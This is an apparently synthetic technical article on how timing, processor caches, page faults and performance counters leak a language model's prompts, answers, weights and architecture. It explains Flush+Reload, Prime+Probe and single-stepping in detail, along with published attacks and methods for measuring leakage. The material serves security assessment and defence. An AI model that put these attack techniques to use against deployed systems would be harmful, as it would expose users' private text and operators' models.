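# Leakage of model parameters and user data through timing, processor caches and performance counters

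## How processors reveal what a model is doing

A side channel is an unintended signal, such as timing or processor cache use, that lets an observer infer a secret without reading it directly. Cryptographers studied side channels first because encryption and signing programs can leak their keys through them. Neural networks run on the same processors and can leak secrets in the same way, but more kinds of secrets are at risk: the network's design, its trained parameters, and the text users send and receive.

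A program can learn which token a language model has just processed by timing its own memory reads. A token is a word or part of a word with a fixed number, and for each token in its input the model fetches one row of a large table. Suppose a second program on the same machine has opened the same model file, so that both programs use one copy of the table in memory. The operating system stops the second program from reading the first one's private data, but both use the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. The second program can clear the table's rows from the cache, wait a moment, then read each row and time the read. One read is faster than the rest because the model has fetched that row in the meantime, and the row's position in the table is the token's number.

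In *I Know What You Said*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025) used this lookup to attack locally run language models. Their spy program needed no special privileges and never sent the model a request. It exploited a secret-dependent access, which is a memory access or branch whose location or outcome depends on a secret value. AES cipher software that uses precomputed tables has the same fault, and attackers can recover keys through it. A trace is the time-ordered record of what an attacker observed during one run of the victim program.

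### What a model consists of, and how it uses memory

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Its architecture is the shape of that series. Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas (2018), in *Cache Telepathy*, count under it the number and types of layers, the connections between them, the size of each layer and its activation function. The weights are the numbers by which a layer multiplies its inputs, and the biases are constants that it adds to the results. The activation function then transforms each result; the common ReLU function, for example, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A fully connected layer, in which every input feeds every output, computes

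output = f(input × W + b)

where W is the matrix of weights, b the list of biases and f the activation function. Weights and biases together are the model's parameters.

To multiply by a weight matrix W in the ordinary way, the processor reads every weight, whatever its value, in an order that depends on the matrix's dimensions. Someone who can follow the memory addresses may therefore learn how large the matrices are and how many multiplications took place, which is information about the architecture, but the addresses don't reveal the values of the weights. Code can leak more when it takes a shortcut that depends on a value. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) cites a timing attack on networks that skip multiplications by zero, in which the time saved reveals how the network classified an input.

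A language model's most exposed memory accesses occur where text is converted to numbers and back. A tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The embedding table holds one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and the model starts by fetching the rows for the prompt's tokens. If the table begins at address A and each row has D numbers of n bytes, the row for token t begins at A + t × D × n, so the address depends directly on the secret token. With 4,096 two-byte numbers per row, which is plausible for a mid-sized model, each row takes up 8 KiB (8,192 bytes).

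Inference, or running a trained model on new input, has two phases. During prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens together, so an observer sees their lookups in scrambled order. During decode, it produces the answer one token at a time and feeds each new token back in through the same embedding table. Gao and colleagues point out that this table therefore exposes both the prompt and the answer, with the answer's tokens in the right order. In *Detokenization Leaks*, Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026) targeted the last step, in which a detokenizer looks up the text for each token number the model has produced.

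The embedding and detokenizer lookups commonly run on the central processor even when a graphics processor (GPU) does the rest of the work. Gao and colleagues describe this as the default for the embedding table in mainstream software for local models. The detokenizer's table also stays on the central processor, while the parameters are typically on the GPU. Moving a model's layers to a GPU therefore does not by itself protect the text.

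### Cache hits and cache misses

A processor cache is small, fast memory in the chip that holds recently used data. An access is a cache hit if the data is already there. Otherwise it is a cache miss, and the processor fetches the data from main memory in fixed units called cache lines, which are 64 bytes long on the processors these studies examine. An observer who detects a hit can infer only that somebody used something within that line's 64 bytes. The 8 KiB row above spans 128 such lines, and a hit on any of them identifies the row.

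Processor caches come in levels. Each core, the part of the chip that executes a program, normally has its own first and second levels, while all cores share the last level. *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks are Practical*, by Liu, Yarom and colleagues, gives typical access times of 4 clock cycles for the first level, about 40 for the last, and more than 150 for data that is not cached and must come from main memory. Many processors also run two programs on one core at the same time, which is called simultaneous multithreading, and those programs share even the first level.

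The side channel exists because programs that the operating system isolates from each other still share a processor cache, and any program can time its own reads.

### Flush+Reload

The lookup described at the start is an example of Flush+Reload. The attacker first flushes a chosen cache line, which removes it from every level of processor cache on every core. The attacker then waits while the victim runs, reloads the line and measures how long the reload takes. The reload is fast if the victim touched the line during the wait and slow otherwise.

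In *FLUSH+RELOAD*, Yarom and Falkner (2014) used the technique against encryption software in a separate virtual machine and recovered on average 96.7% of the bits of a secret key by observing a single signature or decryption. The signal is strong because the times for cache hits and misses hardly overlap. On a desktop with an Intel i5-3470, they measured 44 cycles for virtually every read from the first-level processor cache and 270 to 290 cycles for over 98% of reads from main memory, and they set the threshold between the two at 120 cycles. Their machines were otherwise idle, which makes the attack easier.

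Two kinds of error remain. If the victim reads the line just as the attacker reloads it, the attacker misses the access. Longer waits make this rarer but make the timing less precise. The processor may also prefetch data, loading what it predicts from recent accesses that the program will need next, which makes untouched lines look used. On Intel's Raptor Lake processors, prefetching made the standard form of the technique too imprecise for Gao and colleagues, and they had to work around it.

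Flush+Reload has one demanding requirement: the attacker and victim must share memory pages. A page is the block in which an operating system allocates memory, usually 4 KiB. To save space, the system keeps a single copy of a library or file that several programs have open, and some systems also merge any pages with identical contents (deduplication). This sharing doesn't let either program change the other's data, but Flush+Reload needs only read access, and the attacker can run on a different core from the victim.

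Processes on one machine that use the same library nearly always share the memory that holds its code. Weiss and colleagues found this to be the default for llama.cpp and Hugging Face's Transformers, two libraries that many local language-model products rely on. Processes share data less often, and Gao and colleagues got a shared copy of the model's data by opening the model file read-only or, failing that, through deduplication. Studies disagree on whether the virtual machines of different cloud customers share memory. Liu and colleagues knew of no provider that ignored vendors' advice against this, whereas Yan and colleagues took deduplication to be widespread in public clouds. A defender can only tell by checking the settings of the machine in question.

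### Prime+Probe

An attacker who shares no memory with the victim can instead watch for competition for space in the processor cache. Part of a cache line's address assigns it to one cache set, which holds a fixed number of lines. When the set is full, a new line pushes out an old one.

In Liu and colleagues' version of Prime+Probe, the attacker fills a cache set with its own data (prime), waits while the victim runs, and then times how long it takes to read that data again (probe). If the reads are slow, the victim has used a line from the same set and displaced some of the attacker's data. The attack requires only that the attacker and victim share a processor cache. A TU Graz lecture (2025) lists as advantages that Prime+Probe works without shared memory and without the flush instruction, which is not available in JavaScript, for example.

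The drawback of probing the first-level cache is that it locates the victim's access less precisely than probing the last level. The i5-3470 has a 32 KB first-level data cache with 8 lines per set, which makes 64 sets, and a 6 MB last-level cache with 12 lines per set, which makes 8,192. A slow probe in the first level therefore narrows the victim's access only to one sixty-fourth of all the lines in memory. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens spread evenly over the sets, about 2,000 candidates would remain.

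The last level separates addresses much better and also works across cores, but probing a set there takes about ten times as long as in the first level. The attacker must also work out which of its own addresses fall into the victim's set. In addition, most of the victim's reads never reach the last level, because the core's private levels satisfy them. Liu and colleagues got around this because the last level in Intel processors of the time held a copy of everything in the private levels, so evicting a line from the last level also removed it from the private ones.

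Weiss and colleagues combined two cache attacks. They used Flush+Reload on the detokenizer's shared code to learn when a token was about to be turned into text, and Prime+Probe on the first-level processor cache to learn roughly which table entry the program then read. A trained language model used context to choose among the candidates. A signal can therefore be useful even when a single observation is ambiguous, because ordinary text is predictable enough to make up for much of the missing information.

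### Trusted execution environments

On an ordinary machine, the operating system and the hypervisor (the software that runs several virtual machines on one computer) can read every program's memory directly, without a side channel. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area meant to prevent this by encrypting its memory and blocking access by the machine's operator.

An enclave is a trusted execution environment (TEE) that protects one program, or the sensitive part of one. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) are the best-known example. *AEX-Notify* (Constable, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2023) describes an enclave as a protected region inside an ordinary process, which outside code cannot read and can enter only at fixed points. The operating system is outside the enclave and untrusted, but it still manages the enclave's page tables, which record where each page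 is in physical memory.

A confidential virtual machine is a TEE that protects a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX both provide this protection, and they suit language models well because the model's software can run inside them largely unchanged. *SEV-Step* (Wilke, Wichelmann and colleagues, 2023) explains that AMD's processor encrypts each virtual machine's data before it leaves the chip. Inside the chip, including in the processor cache, a tag on the data keeps virtual machines apart. Encryption conceals the data's contents but does not by itself hide which addresses the program uses.

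Intel tells developers that SGX "is not designed to handle side channel attacks" and leaves it to them to write programs that resist such attacks.

### Signals for those who control the machine

The machine's operator still decides when a protected program runs and which physical memory it uses. Both powers give the operator side channels that an ordinary program does not have.

Page-fault tracking, also known as a controlled channel, means learning which memory pages a program uses by making pages unavailable and recording the faults. When the program touches an unavailable page, it stops and the processor hands control to the operating system, which notes the page number, restores the page and lets the program continue. *Controlled-Channel Attacks* (Xu, Cui and Peinado, 2015) introduced the method with the example of a program that calls one function to greet men and another to greet women.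 If the two functions lie on different pages, the fault reveals the user's sex. The resolution is one page of 4 KiB, but the record is free of noise. Where several functions share a page, the order of the faults usually distinguishes them, often with a sequence of only two or three pages. Xu and colleagues used this method to extract whole text documents from a single run of a protected program. Page-level resolution is also fine enough for some model data, since each 8 KiB row of the embedding table above contains at least one full page that no other row uses.

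The method also works on confidential virtual machines, where the hypervisor blocks access to pages through a second set of page tables. *SparSEEty* (2026) lists attacks of this type on both AMD SEV and Intel TDX. *OTRO* (2026) describes TDXRay, an attack on TDX that combines page blocking with a processor-cache side channel to locate each access more precisely, to within one 64-byte line, while the memory stays encrypted.

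Single-stepping lets a malicious operator observe a protected program one instruction at a time by interrupting it after each one. A processor responds to an interrupt only after finishing the current instruction, so a timer that goes off just after the program resumes lets exactly one instruction run. The tool SGX-Step made this practical against enclaves. In its first evaluation, over 97% of interrupts let exactly one instruction run. The rest let none run, and the operator can recognise and discard them. The operator can then count instructions to tell apart two branches within the same page, time each instruction, or inspect the processor cache after each one. Wilke and colleagues reliably single-stepped virtual machines protected by SEV-SNP and extracted a disk encryption key from one with a single trace. For SGX, Intel has since adopted an extension from Constable and colleagues that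 lets an enclave react to interruptions.

Performance counters are processor registers that count events such as completed ("retired") instructions, branches taken or cache misses. Programmers use them to find out why code is slow. *Flush+Flush* (2015) lists several cache events, including references and misses in the last-level cache and instruction read misses in the first-level cache. The difference between two readings of a counter gives the number of events that occurred in between, but not their order or the addresses involved. More frequent readings shorten the interval that each count covers. Whether a host can read the counters while a protected program runs depends on the hardware and its settings.

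### Three observers

Published attacks assume that one of three kinds of observer can see the leak. These observers' powers differ so much that a result for one is weak evidence about another.

A remote client runs no code on the machine, but it can send requests over a network and time the replies. This gives it only coarse information, which can still be useful. *Ownership Verification of DNN Architectures via Hardware Cache Side Channels* (Lou, Guo and colleagues, 2021) mentions a finding that networks with different numbers of layers take different times to run. Software also causes timing differences. Many serving systems keep a prefix cache, which is unrelated to the processor cache. It stores earlier computation and reuses it when a new prompt begins with the same text, so a reply that starts sooner than usual may show that someone has sent that text before.

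A co-located attacker is an ordinary program or tenant that runs on the same hardware as the victim but does not control the host. It may be a desktop application with undisclosed functions, as in the attack of Gao and colleagues, or a virtual machine that a cloud provider has placed on the same physical machine as the victim's. Yan and colleagues observe that some machine-learning services run code that customers upload, which gives an attacker a way onto the victim's hardware without attracting attention.

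A malicious host is a hypervisor or operating system that works against the program it runs, either because the operator is dishonest or because an intruder has taken over. In *High-Resolution Side Channels for Untrusted Operating Systems*, Hähnel, Cui and Peinado say that an operating system is in a much better position than an unprivileged attacker because it controls most physical resources. It can fix the processor's clock frequency and turn off prefetching, which removes much of the noise that hampers other attackers. It cannot hide everything, however. On SEV-SNP, the owner of the virtual machine receives a signed report that shows, for instance, whether simultaneous multithreading is available.

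| Signal | Finest detail | Who can collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | Duration of a request | Remote client and anyone closer |
| Flush+Reload | One 64-byte cache line | Co-located attacker who shares memory pages with the victim |
| Prime+Probe | One cache set | Co-located attacker or host that shares a processor cache with the victim |
| Page-fault tracking | One 4 KiB page | Malicious host |
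| Single-stepping | One instruction | Malicious host |
| Performance counters | Total of events between two readings | Malicious host, where the hardware allows it; other programs if the operating system permits |

Attacks that need physical access to measure power use or electromagnetic emissions form a separate class. Mohammadi and colleagues describe attackers who attach probes to power lines or hold antennas close to a chip, and they regard cameras, drones and sensors in the field as the natural targets. These measurements can reveal secrets that are hard to obtain from timing, and the survey reports that one electromagnetic attack recovered weights from Nvidia GPUs. Locking the server room gives some protection against probes but does not stop an attack by another program on the same machine. Some processors also report their own power use to software, so measuring power does not always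 require physical access. Wilke and colleagues mention an attack that used such reports to identify instructions inside an AMD virtual machine, although it was demonstrated only on the oldest version of SEV.

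## Planning an assessment and measuring a leak

An assessment begins with a list of the secrets and, for each one, the observer who must not learn it. A deployed language model has up to five secrets: its architecture, its weights, a private adapter, the users' prompts and the model's answers. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a company trains on its own data and adds to an existing model. The list is often shorter, because anyone can download the architecture and weights of an open model such as Llama. A company that serves one has only its adapter and the prompts and answers to protect.

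The observers to test against can differ for each secret. A company may trust its cloud provider with the model's weights, while its users don't trust the provider with their prompts. The assessment then needs to test whether other tenants or remote clients can learn the weights, and whether they or a malicious host can learn the prompts. On a personal computer, the main observer is another program with ordinary user privileges.

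The risk also depends on whether the attacker can send the model requests or has a copy of its weights. An attacker has to learn which signal belongs to which token, and either kind of access can provide that. Gao and colleagues needed no requests, because the public format of the model file gave them the address of every embedding row. *SparSEEty* compares published attacks that reconstruct text and finds that each requires at least one of the two. Keeping an adapter private does little to hinder such attacks. The SparSEEty attack relies on the base model's weights, but it still recovered most of the text from all five tested models with adapters unknown to the attacker. This is probably because fine-tuning had barely changed how the first layer behaves.

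### Finding the components that leak

The assessor then marks every place in the inference software where the memory the program touches or the instructions it runs depend on a secret. Table lookups are the easiest to find. Besides using the embedding and detokenizer tables, the software looks up pieces of the prompt in the tokenizer's hash map, a table that stores each entry at a position computed from its key. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) inferred users' prompts from the host by watching tokenizer and embedding lookups.

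Branches on a secret are harder to spot, since the condition may be deep inside a library. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts, so the text determines which weights the program reads. Speculative decoding has a similar weakness. A small model predicts several tokens ahead, a large one checks them, and the number of correct predictions depends on the text.

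Software can also leak information by skipping work to save time. The system that SparSEEty attacks doesn't read a neuron's outgoing weights when the neuron's output is zero, and which neurons output zero depends on the token. Prefix caches also skip work, as do semantic caches, which reuse earlier results for a new prompt with a similar meaning. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) shows that both kinds of cache can reveal other users' prompts through response times.

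It also helps to mark early returns, where code stops as soon as it has a result. A language model stops generating when it produces an end marker, so the number of steps reveals the answer's length even if every step looks the same.

| Component | Secret | Signal | Observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer's hash map | Prompt | Pages and cache lines used | Malicious host |
| Embedding table | Prompt and answer | Cache lines used | Co-located attacker or malicious host |
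| Detokenizer's table | Answer | Cache sets used | Co-located attacker on the same core |
| Skipping of inactive neurons | Prompt and answer | Pages used | Malicious host |
| Choice of experts | Prompt and answer | Processor cache use | Co-located attacker |
| Speculative decoding | Information about the prompt | Success or failure of each guess | Anyone who can time or count the output of each step |
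| Prefix or semantic cache | Other users' prompts | Response time | Remote client |
| End of generation | Length of the answer | Number of steps | Anyone who can count the steps |
| Matrix multiplication | Architecture | Number and order of memory accesses | Co-located attacker or malicious host |
| Skipping of zeros in an accelerator | Ratio of weights to biases | Traffic between chip and memory | Someone with access to the memory bus |

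The table has no separate row for the private adapter because, as with an ordinary layer, the addresses can reveal its size but not its values. A server that keeps a separate adapter for each customer may still reveal which one it has just used. New optimisations will add rows to the table, and SparSEEty warns that any optimisation can leak if its behaviour depends on the input or the model.

### From traces to bits

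Reading the code shows where a leak could be. To measure how much an observer learns from it, the assessor runs the model on known inputs, records a trace of each run and labels it with the input. The assessor then trains a classifier on some of the traces and checks whether it can tell the inputs apart in the others. Collecting labelled traces is called profiling, and *Learning to Localize Leakage of Cryptographic Sensitive Variables* (2025) describes it as the basis of most attacks that learn from a cipher device's power use or emissions. A good first test uses two prompts that differ in a single token but have the same length, because otherwise the classifier may be detecting only the difference in length.

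Accuracy means little without a baseline. If 80% of users give the same answer to a question, an attacker who always guesses that answer is right 80% of the time without any trace. Zhang, Cheu and colleagues (2025), in *SNPeek*, correct for this by measuring how much of the possible improvement over the best blind guess the attacker achieves:

normalised advantage = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

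An accuracy of 90% gives a normalised advantage of 0.8 when the attacker is choosing between two equally likely inputs, but only 0.5 when the baseline accuracy is 80%.

Mutual information expresses the leak in bits, which makes it possible to compare secrets with different numbers of possible values. For a secret X and an observation Y, it is

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) × log₂[ p(x,y) / (p(x) × p(y)) ] = H(X) − H(X|Y)

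The sum runs over every pair of a secret value x and an observation y, and p is probability. *MicroWalk* (2018) uses this sum to find side channels in compiled programs. H(X) is the entropy of the secret, which is the observer's uncertainty in bits before seeing the trace, and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. *Did we learn from LLC Side Channel Attacks?* (2017) notes that the result is zero if the trace is independent of the secret and H(X) if the trace determines the secret.

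A token drawn from eight equally likely candidates carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the trace reveals which of four pairs the token belongs to, but not which token of the pair it is, one bit of uncertainty remains and the trace leaks 3 − 1 = 2 bits. That is two thirds of the information, although the attacker's best guess is right only half the time, up from one time in eight. The surrounding text will often show which token of the pair is correct. With a realistic vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, all equally likely, each token carries about 15 bits.

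Because mutual information is an average, it can hide a serious leak that affects few values. If a trace identifies one of 1,024 equally likely tokens with certainty but looks the same for all the others, the mutual information is only about 0.01 out of a possible 10 bits, yet anyone who uses that token is fully exposed. An assessor should also look at the results for individual tokens, especially sensitive ones.

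Testing each point of a trace separately can also miss a leak. *Learning to Localize Leakage* describes cases in which a measurement reveals something about the secret only when combined with another measurement. For example, a program might combine a secret bit with a random bit so that the result is 1 only when the two differ. Neither the random bit nor the result reveals the secret by itself, but an observer who sees both can work it out.

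### What repeated runs add

Noise protects a secret only if the attacker can't repeat the observation. Suppose an attacker wants the answer to a yes/no question, such as whether a particular weight is zero, and each observation is wrong 10% of the time. The attacker observes five runs and takes the majority. The vote is wrong only if at least three of the five observations are wrong, which has a probability of

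10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

Taking the majority vote of five observations reduces the error from 10% to about 0.9%. If yes and no are equally likely beforehand, a single observation gives 0.53 bits of information and the majority vote gives 0.93. This assumes that errors are independent. If the processor prefetches the same untouched cache line on every run, the same error recurs and voting doesn't remove it.

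Weights stay the same between runs, so an attacker can average over many runs, and even a signal that is nearly useless in one run can threaten the weights. The relevant measure for weights is therefore the number of runs an attacker needs to reach a given error rate. The same measure applies to the system prompt, a standing instruction that the operator puts before each user's text, because it recurs in every request. A user's prompt may pass through the model only once, so the relevant measure for user prompts and answers is accuracy from a single trace.

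An attacker can also observe the same secret more than once in a single run. An output token normally goes through both the detokenizer and the embedding table, so an attacker who watches both has two chances to identify it.

### SNPeek: automated measurement on AMD processors

SNPeek, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the security conference NDSS in 2026, is an open toolkit that automates much of this work for virtual machines protected by AMD SEV-SNP. It measures what a malicious host could learn. A modified hypervisor tracks page faults, and at each fault the toolkit records the page and whether the program was fetching code or accessing data. It can also record which of the page's 64 cache lines the program used, which of the page's 256 encrypted 16-byte blocks changed, and performance counter readings.

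Zhang and colleagues left single-stepping out of their evaluation, partly because it is slow. A test program that normally finished in 0.46 milliseconds took 0.56 seconds with page-fault tracking and 8.67 seconds once they added single-stepping. Page-fault tracking alone slowed the program more than a thousandfold, which they consider acceptable for an offline audit.

The toolkit estimates leakage with two kinds of classifier. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, uses counts that the researchers designed, such as the number of pages used or how often each block changed. If it succeeds, the counts it relied on help to locate the leak. An LSTM, a neural network for sequences, learns from the order of events and can find patterns that the counts miss, but those patterns are harder to trace to their source. Both train on 80% of the traces, and the reported scores come from the other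 20%.

Zhang and colleagues tried SNPeek on three privacy applications, none of them a neural network. The first, from Google's Project Oak, looks up entries in a database without letting the host learn which ones. The unprotected version leaked plainly: page and cache accesses differed between individual keys. The researchers then tested two protected versions. One scans the whole database for every request. The other is the messaging service Signal's implementation of oblivious RAM (ORAM), a technique that moves data around so that the addresses don't depend on the item requested. The classifiers had to distinguish ten lookups of the first entry from nine lookups of the first followed by one of the last, with 1,500 traces of each sequence. The scores are normalised advantages:

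| Protection | Logistic regression, all counts | LSTM, pages only | LSTM, pages and encrypted blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scan | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| Signal's ORAM | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.32 |

A score of 0.80 means that the classifier was right 90% of the time. The scores of 0.02 and 0.03 are not evidence of a leak, because with 600 test traces, chance typically shifts the score by about 0.04. The high scores depend on watching encrypted memory change, which SEV-SNP permits on the processors tested. Signal wrote its ORAM for Intel SGX, which doesn't leak in the same way, so the result doesn't show a flaw in Signal's own service. AMD replied in a notice, also titled *SNPeek* (2026), that the techniques were already known and are outside its threat model.

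The second application collects data from many users and publishes only the common entries, with random noise added for privacy. In a simplified version, the attacker submitted 99 copies of one web address and tried to tell whether the target had submitted the same address or a different one. Logistic regression was right every time, because a second address adds a pass to one of the program's loops. In a harder test, the attacker tried to identify which of 301 addresses the target had visited, and the normalised advantage was 0.44.

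The third application lets outside companies run small programs on protected data. Zhang and colleagues wrote a malicious program that signalled its input to the host at 497 kilobits per second without errors. That rate shows how fast a program can leak data on purpose, which matters to anyone who runs customers' code next to a model, but it doesn't estimate how much honest inference software leaks. TDXRay, a similar open toolkit for Intel TDX, is more relevant to language models because Hornetz and colleagues tried it on a Llama model.

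### How an assessment goes wrong

A classifier tested on the traces it learned from can score well by memorising them, even if nothing leaks. Using separate traces helps, but traces from one session still share a memory layout. Hugging Face's tokenizer library may arrange its detokenizer table differently each time it starts, so Weiss and colleagues profile the same long-running process that they later attack. TDXRay also depends on a stable layout, since according to *OTRO* the attacker locates the tokenizer's table once and can use the result until the process restarts. Testing within one process is fair if the real attacker can send it known prompts. If the attacker can only practise on a copy, the test traces must come from another process. In either case, the test prompts should be new to the classifier.

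Testing on an idle machine overstates what a co-located attacker can do. On a busy server, other programs disturb the processor cache, and requests from several users may run together, which mixes their accesses. The assessor should reproduce that load. A malicious host, however, can create quiet conditions itself, for example by giving the victim its own core and turning off simultaneous multithreading. Zhang and colleagues also reserved part of the processor cache, which widened the timing difference that their Prime+Probe attack relies on from about 40 cycles to more than 700. Page faults and changes in encrypted memory are free of this noise.

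The opposite mistake is to test with a weaker attacker than the threat model allows. If the developers of the full scan had relied on page-level signals or on logistic regression, they would have approved code that lets a host tell the two sequences apart nine times out of ten. The choice of signals also matters in attacks on language models. When SparSEEty monitored 100 randomly chosen neurons in OPT-6.7b, the reconstructed text scored below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 for overlap with the original. With 100 neurons chosen for their joint entropy, the score was close to 1. A low score is therefore only a lower bound on the leak. The assessor should record the signals, the classifier and the number of traces with the score, so that a retest after a fix can use the same setup.

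## Checking whether the architecture leaks

This check matters when a company keeps its network's design secret and runs the network on a machine shared with other people's programs. Open models don't need it because their architecture is already public. Two attacks from 2018, Cache Telepathy and DeepRecon, showed that another program on the same machine can learn a great deal about the design. Both targeted image-recognition networks running on software that is now old, so they are more useful for understanding how the leak arises than for predicting what a current deployment reveals.

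### Why layer sizes show in the processor cache

Neural networks spend most of their running time multiplying matrices, and the size of a layer determines the size of its matrices. In a fully connected layer, the weight matrix has one row for each input and one column for each output.

Image networks consist mostly of convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. Each filter produces one channel, a grid of numbers that the next layer takes as input. Software commonly turns the whole layer into a single multiplication of an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix, where

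m = width × height of the output

k = number of input channels × (filter width)²

n = number of filters

Large matrices don't fit into the faster levels of processor cache, so matrix libraries cut them into blocks that fit and work through the blocks in nested loops. A larger matrix needs more passes. The block sizes are constants in the library's code, so anyone who can count the passes can estimate the matrix dimensions m, k and n. The attacker counts the passes by monitoring the cache lines that hold the library's instructions, without seeing the weights.

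### From loop passes to layer sizes: Cache Telepathy

Yan and colleagues attacked two widely used matrix libraries, the open-source OpenBLAS and Intel's closed-source MKL. They worked out MKL's block sizes by gradually enlarging a matrix until the library needed one more pass.

On the test machine, OpenBLAS cut m into blocks of 512, k into blocks of 256 and n into blocks of 16,384. The innermost loop runs through m, the middle one through k and the outermost through n. On every inner pass, the library copies a block of the first matrix into a buffer and multiplies it. On the first inner pass, it also copies the second matrix, 24 columns at a time. Each pass of the middle loop therefore produces a recognisable pattern of one copy from the first matrix, a series of copies from the second, then more copies from the first. The attacker checks one cache line in each of the two copying functions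 every 2,000 clock cycles.

Suppose a layer has 256 filters, each 3 × 3, its input has 256 channels, and its output measures 56 × 56. Then m = 3,136, k = 2,304 and n = 256. The attacker does not know these values but sees the pattern nine times, each time with 7 copies from the first matrix and 11 from the second.

- **n:** Eleven copies of up to 24 columns mean 241 to 264 columns. The outer loop must have run only once, because a full block of 16,384 columns would take 683 copies.
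- **k:** The nine middle passes take equally long, so each covers a full block, and k = 9 × 256 = 2,304.
- **m:** There are seven inner passes. OpenBLAS divides the remainder equally between the last two, and each of these takes about 56% as long as a full pass. So m = 5 × 512 + 2 × 0.5625 × 512 = 3,136.

The attacker then converts these numbers into the layer's design. Yan and colleagues assume that designers choose multiples of 64 for the number of filters, which leaves 256 as the only possible number. The attacker already knows from the previous layer's trace that the previous layer has 256 filters, so this layer receives 256 channels. Dividing k by 256 gives 9, so the filters are 3 × 3. The output has 3,136 positions, or 56 × 56.

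Real timings are less exact, and the method gives only a range when m is at most 1,024 or k is at most 512 (twice the block size). Arithmetic often resolves the uncertainty. For one layer of ResNet-50, the trace placed k between 68 and 384 and the number of filters in the previous layer at about 118. That number is also the layer's channel count, and k must equal the channel count times the square of the filter width. A width of 2 would make k about 118 × 4 = 472, which is above 384, so the width had to be 1.

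An attacker can infer some of the connections between layers from the pauses between multiplications. ResNet-50 has shortcuts, which add the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one. The addition takes time, so the next multiplication starts later than the layer sizes alone would explain. The two outputs must also have the same dimensions, which narrows down where the shortcut began. An attacker can also learn about the activation function by watching for calls to the system's mathematics library. Sigmoid and tanh generally make these calls, but ReLU is simple enough not to need them.

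### How far the candidates shrank

Yan and colleagues tested the attack on ResNet-50 and on VGG-16, an older network without shortcuts. The attacker and the victim ran as separate processes on different cores of a four-core Intel Xeon, and the victim used a single thread. The table gives the number of architectures that remained possible.

| Network | Before the attack | Library | After Flush+Reload | After Prime+Probe |
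|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 5.4 × 10¹² | OpenBLAS | 16 | 16 |
| VGG-16 | 5.4 × 10¹² | MKL | 64 | 1,936 |
| ResNet-50 | 6 × 10⁴⁶ | OpenBLAS | 512 | 512 |
| ResNet-50 | 6 × 10⁴⁶ | MKL | 6,144 | 5.7 × 10¹⁵ |

If every candidate is equally likely, the attack on VGG-16 under OpenBLAS reduces the uncertainty from about 42 bits to 4. The starting figures depend heavily on what is counted. They apply when the attacker already knows the number and types of layers, and they cover only distinct layers or modules, of which VGG-16 has five. In the first version of their paper, Yan and colleagues counted all sixteen layers and arrived at 4 × 10³⁵ candidates for the same network. The number of candidates left after the attack is therefore a better guide to the risk than the starting number.

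That number also depends on the network having conventional layer sizes. If the attacker could not assume multiples of 64, the 11 copies in the example would leave 24 possible filter counts for that layer alone. The architecture of a network with unusual layer sizes is therefore harder to infer than that of VGG-16 or ResNet-50.

Some features stayed ambiguous. A network can shrink an image with a pooling layer, which merges neighbouring positions, or with a stride, which skips positions, and both give the same matrix sizes. In the last two of ResNet-50's four modules, the pauses were too short to reveal the shortcuts. MKL also handles small matrices with a single loop, which at best reveals the largest dimension and the product of the other two. Prime+Probe recovered nothing useful from that loop, which is why ResNet-50 had 5.7 × 10¹⁵ candidates. Without the last module, there would be 41,472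 candidates.

To find the right candidate, the attacker has to train each one and compare its accuracy with the victim's. Yan and colleagues assumed two days of GPU time per candidate at $3 an hour, and estimated that the search would cost about $2,000 for VGG-16 and $74,000 for ResNet-50 under OpenBLAS. For ResNet-50 under MKL, they estimated more than $884,000, even with Flush+Reload. Although MKL wasn't designed to resist the attack, using it instead of OpenBLAS made the search for ResNet-50 about twelve times as expensive.

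### Reading the order of the layers: DeepRecon

The DeepRecon attack targets the framework, the software layer above the matrix library. TensorFlow, for example, calls a particular function for each kind of operation, in the order the network runs them. In *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Davinroy and colleagues (2018) used Flush+Reload to record these calls for eight kinds of operation, including convolutions, ReLUs, pooling and the merging of shortcuts. Another function marks the start of each request, which lets the attacker separate one run from the next.

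The trace gives the sequence of operations but not their sizes, so two networks with the same sequence and different layer widths look alike. However, the attack doesn't depend on the matrix library. Hong and colleagues argue that it should work even when GPUs do the arithmetic, because the monitored functions belong to the framework's core.

A single request gave a nearly complete count of the network's operations. For VGG19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, the results table lists an error of 1.1 out of 62 operations, and for ResNet50 2.3 out of 173. These figures compare the average count from ten observations with the true count, so an operation missed in one run can cancel out an extra one in another. The paper's text gives somewhat higher errors, 2.6 and 3.1. Hong and colleagues then used their knowledge of standard networks to group the operations into familiar blocks, and identified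 ResNet50 despite the errors.

They also trained decision trees, a simple kind of classifier, to recognise 13 well-known networks from the counts, with 50 observations of each network. Accuracy averaged 90.5% over five rounds of testing, which is a fairer figure than the best tree's 100%. Guessing would be right one time in 13, so the normalised advantage is about 0.90. Identifying which of five families a network belonged to was easier, with an average accuracy of 99.4%.

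Hong and colleagues tried two defences. In the first, a decoy process trains a tiny network at the same time and calls the same functions, so the attacker cannot tell which process made a call. The attacker's error for ResNet50 rose from 2.9 operations to between 1,282 and 2,211, while inference time rose from 17.9 seconds to between 23.8 and 26.3. The second defence adds layers that do nothing useful and splits up the paths around shortcuts. Applied to the first three of ResNet50's sixteen blocks, it raised the error only to 29 operations and slowed inference by about a third.

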